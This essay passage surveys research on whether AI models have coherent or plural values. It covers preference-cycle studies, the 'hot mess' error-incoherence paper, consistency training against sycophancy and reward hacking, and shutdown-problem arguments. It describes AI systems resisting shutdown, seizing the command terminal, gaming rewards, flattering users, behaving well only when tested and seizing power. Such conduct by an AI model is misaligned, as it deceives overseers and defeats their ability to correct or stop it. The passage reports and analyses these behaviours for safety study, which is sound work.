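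The test is also lenient, because a model passes even if the improvements make no difference to it. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed remarkably little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. It may have passed many comparisons because it preferred one option so strongly that no step on the ladder changed its choice. This need not be a fault, since someone who cares much more about ending a war than about her savings will choose peace over every bank balance on the ladder. But the score doesn't distinguish an agent that tracks improvements carefully from one that hardly notices them.

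When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models chose the higher one about 97% of the time. So a model that fails the main test usually has a circular preference. It prefers the improved version of A to A, and A to B, but B to the improved version of A.

Ajayi and colleagues found that circular preferences were common, while Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three at random from very varied outcomes, most of which are far apart in value and so easy to rank, such as a pet parrot, a cured disease and a nuclear war. Ajayi and colleagues compared neighbouring steps on a ladder, where a small inconsistency is enough to produce a circle, and each ladder had several chances to fail. The two teams also tested different models. Their results are compatible if models are coherent about large differences in value and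 unreliable about small ones.

Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on personal freedom and religion, and suggested that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But only three of the 100 ladders concern personal freedom and only one concerns religion, so the finding may not hold up.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) cite both studies to argue that models will become more coherent. They note that larger models had more consistent preferences in the first study and that reasoning reduced incoherence in the second. They add that developers increasingly train models for consistency directly, for example by teaching them to behave the same way when an irrelevant detail of a question changes. If so, future models may be more coherent because developers trained them to be, and their coherence won't show that intelligence alone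 leads to it.

### The "hot mess" paper

Researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether failures of AI systems look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

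The researchers gave models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually asking each at least 30 times. Most questions had a fixed set of answers, so they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Two other versions gave similar results. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Much stronger models have since overtaken all of them.

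Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and with the number of actions it took on programming tasks. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at a question had more error-incoherence than its shorter attempts at the same question, even though they were about as accurate. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So a long attempt may often be the result of a model's reasoning going off track, rather than the cause.

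The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence on easy questions but the same amount or more on the hardest ones, where Hägele and colleagues describe the trend as noisy. They also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models had lower errors overall, but bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers took this to suggest that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

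Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, its error-incoherence is 60%. Averaging six answers cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 20%. Averaging doesn't help an agent that has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents and are less likely to come from consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They made an exception for models trained on the wrong target, whose errors could become more systematic as the models improve.

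#### Objections and replies

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that the paper's definition of "incoherence" is very different from the usual meaning. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost the highest possible incoherence score, even though it would rarely be far wrong. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that none of the experiments supported predictions about superintelligent systems.

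One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team revised their blog post and the paper, which now uses "error-incoherence". But another researcher defended the main argument, that a very capable model's few errors are less likely to add up to the pursuit of a harmful goal if they are inconsistent. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show up as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

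That defence works best when an agent acts on its hidden goal during the tests. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power would show no bias beforehand. An agent can also have a settled policy and still produce varied outcomes. When the violinist tosses a coin between the festival and the trip, her summers vary even though she follows Nash's rule exactly. If someone scored her against a target of always going to the festival, half her summers would count as errors, and much of the error would be variance.

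Two further critiques concern what the measure can show about causes. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results, so the results can't establish the paper's conclusion. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts that errors become less systematic as models reason for longer, but attributes this to at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

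Hägele and colleagues also reported an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. But as one reader of the first critique pointed out, the survey's questions covered both how well a single fixed utility function explains a subject's behaviour and how much the subject undermines itself. A person who cares about her job, her family and playing the violin is harder to describe with one such function than a thermostat, which only regulates temperature, even if she never undermines her own goals.

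### Consistent answers, transitive choices and unified goals

Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning usually made models more coherent, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with less coherence. These findings don't conflict, because one team checked whether preferences were in a consistent order and the other measured how errors varied. Neither tried to find out whether a model has one final goal or many. An agent can do well on any one of these counts and badly on the others:

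| Agent | Same answer every time | No circular preferences | One final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist who always splits her hours evenly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Academic who always ranks the contracts in a circle | Yes | No | No |
| Miser who always pays to swap silver for gold and back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Music lover who tosses a coin between equally good concerts | No | Yes | Yes |

If the dean asked the academic about the contracts a thousand times, her choices would never vary, and he could take $60 from her on every round. The music lover's choices vary from week to week, but nobody can exploit her because she doesn't mind which concert she hears.

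Ngo expects models to systematize their values. To test this, researchers would have to check whether a few broad values explain models' choices better as the models become more capable, including their choices in new situations. A good fit to separate utilities for 500 outcomes doesn't show this, because each utility could have a different reason behind it. GPT-4o's rankings of parrots, elections and lives might be consistent even if no common value explains them.

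These measurements can help someone who already knows what she wants from an agent. For example, a person choosing a model to manage her savings has good reason to prefer one without circular preferences. But Rawls's man who counts blades of grass could give the same answer every time, rank all lawns consistently and have only one final goal. That consistency wouldn't prove that he is rational, but anyone who thinks he is irrational needs an argument about what is worth wanting.

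## Whether to push agents toward coherence or keep their values diverse

The violinist may be fully rational in keeping several values and leaving some unranked. But parents, teachers and AI developers influence what other agents will want, and the violinist influences what she will want in ten years. Any of them might prefer to produce an agent with more coherent values.

Coherence has practical advantages. An agent that weighs its goals consistently doesn't pay $60 to get its own contract back, as the academic did, and it doesn't keep reopening conflicts it has already settled. Other people can also plan around it. If the violinist always puts exams before rehearsals and rehearsals before parties, the rest of her quartet know when she will turn up. But being predictable doesn't make an agent helpful to others, since a cellist who never turns up is predictable too.

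### Making a person's preferences coherent

One proposal treats AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want, as a matter of making people more coherent. The AI obeys commands typed at a terminal and tries to work out the preferences behind them. A danger is that it will seize the terminal and type easier commands. Under this proposal, seizing the terminal would be a kind of incoherence, because the preferences coming through it would change abruptly, just as they would if a stranger pushed the user aside. A well-designed AI would avoid causing such a change.

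The user's family, friends, culture and government have all shaped her values, often on purpose. The AI would therefore have to build a consistent utility function from preferences that conflict partly because other agents have influenced them. It should let her preferences change as she learns more, but not manipulate her into changing them.

The proposal's author calls it incomplete, and the gap is large. The academic could break her circle by reversing any one of three preferences, and an AI that aimed only to make her coherent would have no reason to choose one over another. The author suggests finding the dominant part of a person and filling in its preferences. In Allport's miser that part is thrift, so the AI would help him hoard more efficiently. The author also wants to keep only the influences that people endorse, but a contented miser endorses his thrift. To do better by him, the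 AI would need some view about what is worth wanting.

### Training models to agree with themselves

Language models already rank very different outcomes fairly consistently, and developers can train them to be more consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score related answers together instead of one at a time. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Each answer may look reasonable alone, so the fault appears only when someone compares the answers it gives to users with different opinions.

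One of their training objectives is to maximize

L + λE[φ]

L measures how good the answers are individually. φ is 0 if a set of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, E[φ] is its average, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Suppose L is the share of questions a model answers well. A model that answers 90% of them well but is inconsistent 20% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.2λ. A model that refuses to answer anything is perfectly consistent and scores 0, so it scores higher than the first model if λ is above 4.5. Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They warn about empty solutions like this one, and they say consistency could also make a model rigid where a task calls for flexibility.

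*llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* proposes something more ambitious, using similar training in the hope of unifying a model's whole character. A developer would write many versions of one prompt, such as "Alice and Bob are talking together" and "Bob and Alice are talking together", and train the model to behave alike on all of them. The author expects this to make the model more predictable and less like a collection of separate personas. If models are going to unify their values dangerously anyway, the author would also prefer that it happen gradually, so that people could see it coming.

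Consistency training can spread good behaviour. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. The model became less sycophantic, and the same method made it harder to trick into answering dangerous requests. The training extended the model's existing good behaviour to more situations rather than teaching it new good behaviour.

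It can spread bad behaviour in the same way. Suppose a developer asks a model each question three times and trains it on the majority answer. If each answer has a 30% chance of being bad, the majority is bad about 22% of the time, but if that chance is 60%, the majority is bad about 65% of the time.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this danger by applying seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63% of runs, and broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad advice fell in 72%. But sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, and usually got worse.

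Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent strategy. Sycophantic models praise and agree in much the same way every time, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. This explanation is tentative. Retraining models on their own answers without selecting for agreement also produced much of the improvement in reward hacking, though it didn't make sycophancy worse. The models were also small and their faults artificial. Still, the results fit those of Irpan and colleagues, whose model usually answered well without a misleading cue. In one of Africa and Mani's comparisons, sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points in base models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. They recommend correcting stable faults before training for consistency, and testing again afterwards.

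A reader of the coherentization proposal made the more basic objection that future AIs will be dangerous largely because they are coherent. An AI that keeps switching between goals would do less damage than one that consistently pursues a harmful goal. The reader thought training AIs to be more coherent would be useful for studying dangerous systems early, but probably a bad idea for products.

Pres and colleagues take seriously a similar worry, that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately is easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to keep up across many related questions. Their reply is reassuring only if the questions cover the situations that matter, such as a real chance to seize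 power.

### Berlin's warning

Berlin's case for pluralism was political as well as philosophical. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he blamed the slaughter of individuals in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations above all on the belief that all genuine values must fit together in some final harmony. Someone who expects such a harmony can see almost any sacrifice that brings it nearer as justified.

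Suppose a ruler thinks a perfect society would be worth as much as a billion lives, and that a purge would make it one percentage point more likely. By his reckoning, the purge is worth up to ten million lives. Berlin denied that a perfect society was possible, because he thought ultimate ends conflict. He also noticed that revolutionaries tend to claim that their opponents' "real selves" want the revolution too. The designers of an AI that completes people's preferences could make much the same claim to a user who complained.

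But someone can have a single final goal without believing in a final harmony. A hedonist may think that pleasures always compete and that grand plans usually fail. A violinist who lives only for music is no threat to anyone, while a ruler with five final goals can still force his preferred mix of them on everyone else. Berlin himself quotes Benjamin Constant, who thought the real cause of oppression was the accumulation of power, whoever held it. If Constant was right, limiting a ruler's power protects people better than giving him more varied values.

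### Maximizing the wrong thing

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, gave a related warning to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible. Maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, and he thought this was a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists can't reliably define or measure the good, and they disagree about it. Some think the future will be better the more people it contains, while others think nearly the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if they pursued their goals without restraint.

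Karnofsky also expected uncompromising maximizers to make bad friends. They might break a promise when something more useful came up, or exaggerate to raise money for a good charity.

Karnofsky thought they would probably be maximizing badly, since honesty and loyalty usually lead to better results in the long run, but he doubted that this argument would persuade enough people. If 80% of utilitarians decided that their theory required honesty and 20% decided that it didn't, the whole community would become noticeably less trustworthy. So spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. He added that honesty seemed good to him apart from its effects.

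In 2022 he thought effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers because they were moderate people with a mixture of values. That November, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a prominent effective altruist, collapsed. Afterward he said he would now make that part of the essay less reassuring.

One reader thought the stronger pressures push people away from maximizing. People want to be liked, enjoy normal life and fear looking odd, so they may need reminding of what is important about maximizing. The reader agreed that uncertainty about values strongly favours moderation, but whether it does depends on some arithmetic.

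### Dividing a hundred units

Greenberg's philosophy of life, described in *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023), advises people to work out what they value for its own sake and then use effective methods to get more of it. It also advises them to avoid value traps and not to let one value crowd out the rest, which can happen when someone loses an argument to a better-read philosopher. Greenberg and Ace recommend balancing values according to how much a person cares about each and how easy each is to promote. They accept values that people develop through experience, so the violinist's love of music counts.

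Effectiveness and balance can pull apart, however. Suppose someone has 100 units of time or money to divide between two values, which she weights at 0.51 and 0.49. If each unit achieves as much as the last and she gives x units to the first value, her total is

0.51x + 0.49(100 − x) = 49 + 0.02x

This is highest when x is 100, so the second value gets nothing, although she cares about it almost as much as the first. If the second value became 5% easier to promote, its effective weight would rise to about 0.515 and it would get everything instead.

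Now suppose that returns diminish, so that her total is 0.51√x + 0.49√(100 − x). At the best split, the last unit spent on each value adds the same amount:

0.51/√x = 0.49/√(100 − x)

The solution is to give about 52 units to the first value and 48 to the second. Making the second value 5% easier to promote would change the split only to about 51 and 49.

The weights could also be probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that only the first value matters, and 49% sure that only the second does, faces the same sum. With constant returns, she maximizes expected value by staking everything on the first. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a maximizer moderate. (A bargaining rule such as Nash's would split the units evenly even with constant returns, but she would then no longer be maximizing expected value.)

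Diminishing returns are common in private life, where the twentieth hour of practice in a week is rarely as rewarding as the first. They are less reliable in charity, because one person's donations are usually too small to change how much good the next pound does. A donor who cares slightly more about one cause may then have no reason to give to another. Valuism's advice to balance one's values is therefore easier to justify for how the violinist spends her evenings than for how she donates.

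Diminishing returns also don't protect a value that she has left out. Suppose she cares equally about music, friendship and health, but forgets health when planning how to use 100 units of resources. If her true total is the sum of the square roots of the amounts she gives to each value, she gets about 14.1 by giving 50 units each to music and friendship, but would have gotten about 17.3 by splitting the units equally among all three. If the values depend on one another, so that her total is the product of the three amounts, forgetting health reduces it to zero. Karnofsky's warning applies most strongly to this second case.

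### Would mixed goals make a machine safer?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any final goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could do more for the goal if it kept running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that they consider goals one at a time. A machine might have many final goals, including respect for what people want. Even if resisting shutdown would serve one goal, it might set back others, so we can't predict what the machine will do without knowing all its goals and their weights. It is even harder to show that the machine would resist shutdown when staying on would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be bad for many of the goals it might have.

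A small weight on respect for people may restrain a weak machine but have no effect on a powerful one. Suppose a machine gets 1 unit of utility per paperclip and w units for obeying an order to shut down. If staying on would let it make 10 more paperclips, it obeys as long as w is above 10. If staying on would let it make a million more, w has to be above a million. If utility instead grew with the square root of the number of paperclips, and the machine had none yet, a w of just over 1,000 would be enough.

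Having many goals could also make a machine more dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. If an AI had fifty preferences, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable preference would be about 92%.

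The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that such a preference gives the machine some reason to seize power, but perhaps not enough, because the machine may also object to the methods it would have to use or worry about what will happen if it fails. A single insatiable preference would be decisive only if the machine had almost no reason not to take over.

### Goals that work as filters

Carlsmith accepts that if a machine optimized the entire future for slightly wrong values, people would probably find the result close to worthless. He concludes that instead of trying to build a machine to optimize the future, developers should build one that follows instructions and rejects any plan to escape human control. He thinks its motives for doing so don't need to be exactly right, or even very human.

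His reason is that such motives can work as filters. An honest salesman doesn't try to be as honest as possible. He rules out dishonest plans and then chooses the most profitable of the rest. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Plan | Profit | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer every passing doubt | 4 | 10 |
| Describe the product fairly | 10 | 8 |
| Hide a defect | 12 | 2 |

He would hide the defect if he maximized profit, and share every doubt if he maximized honesty. If he instead rejects any plan that scores below 7 for honesty, he describes the product fairly. He would still do so if his idea of honesty were slightly odd and he gave that plan a 7.5 or a 9. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing pictures of cats, which a program can do well enough even if its concept of a cat differs a little from ours. That difference would matter far more if the program had to design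 the most catlike picture possible.

A filter is much less reliable when the machine has many harmful plans to choose from. If the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and the machine has only five, there is about a 99.5% chance that the filter blocks all of them. If the machine has ten thousand, about ten will get through, and the machine may choose one of them because it works so well. This problem is one reason Carlsmith also wants developers to limit what a machine is able to do. He thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, since a machine that would accept no risk of breaking a rule might be too cautious to be useful.

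An agent with filters can look incoherent over time. It may refuse to tell one lie today even if refusing will lead it to tell five next week, so it isn't trying to minimize its lies. Carlsmith answers that it can still have consistent preferences each time it chooses. Like Bales, he thinks an agent may have better uses for its effort than making itself immune to money pumps.

Some researchers would go further and deliberately leave a machine's preferences incomplete. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who built on Thornley's ideas and trained simple agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent has no reason to delay its shutdown, but it still tries to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that it can end up with far fewer coins than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or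 press a button that lengthens the game and collect a hundred. An ordinary agent presses the button. Cullen's agents would choose the length at random and average 50.5 coins. That loss may be acceptable if machines would otherwise resist shutdown in an emergency, but Thorstad thinks the leading arguments haven't yet shown that they would.

### Consistent agents with different values

Coherence and diverse values are often compatible, since an agent can trade off several final goals at a steady rate. They conflict only if diversity means leaving some options unranked, as the violinist does with her two careers, or if coherence means having fewer and simpler values.

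Pres and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a language model that serves people with different values. The model should give similar answers to users who have stated the same values, however they phrase the question, and it shouldn't impose one group's values on another. If the violinist and her father both asked how she should spend her evenings, a consistent model could give them different advice. But if they asked for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, it should tell them both it is 7, even if her father is sure it is 14. Somebody has to decide which answers can depend on the user's values, and people will disagree about some of them.

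Agents can also remain diverse as a group when each of them maximizes. Suppose a thousand students choose between medicine and music, and each puts everything into whichever she values slightly more. If their weights vary, some will choose medicine and others music. If they all take the advice of one AI that gives medicine a weight of 0.51 and music 0.49, and treats each student's choice separately, all thousand will go to medical school. If the AI instead planned for the whole town with the same weights, and the value of each profession grew with the square root of the number of people in it, it would send about 520 students into medicine and 480 into music.
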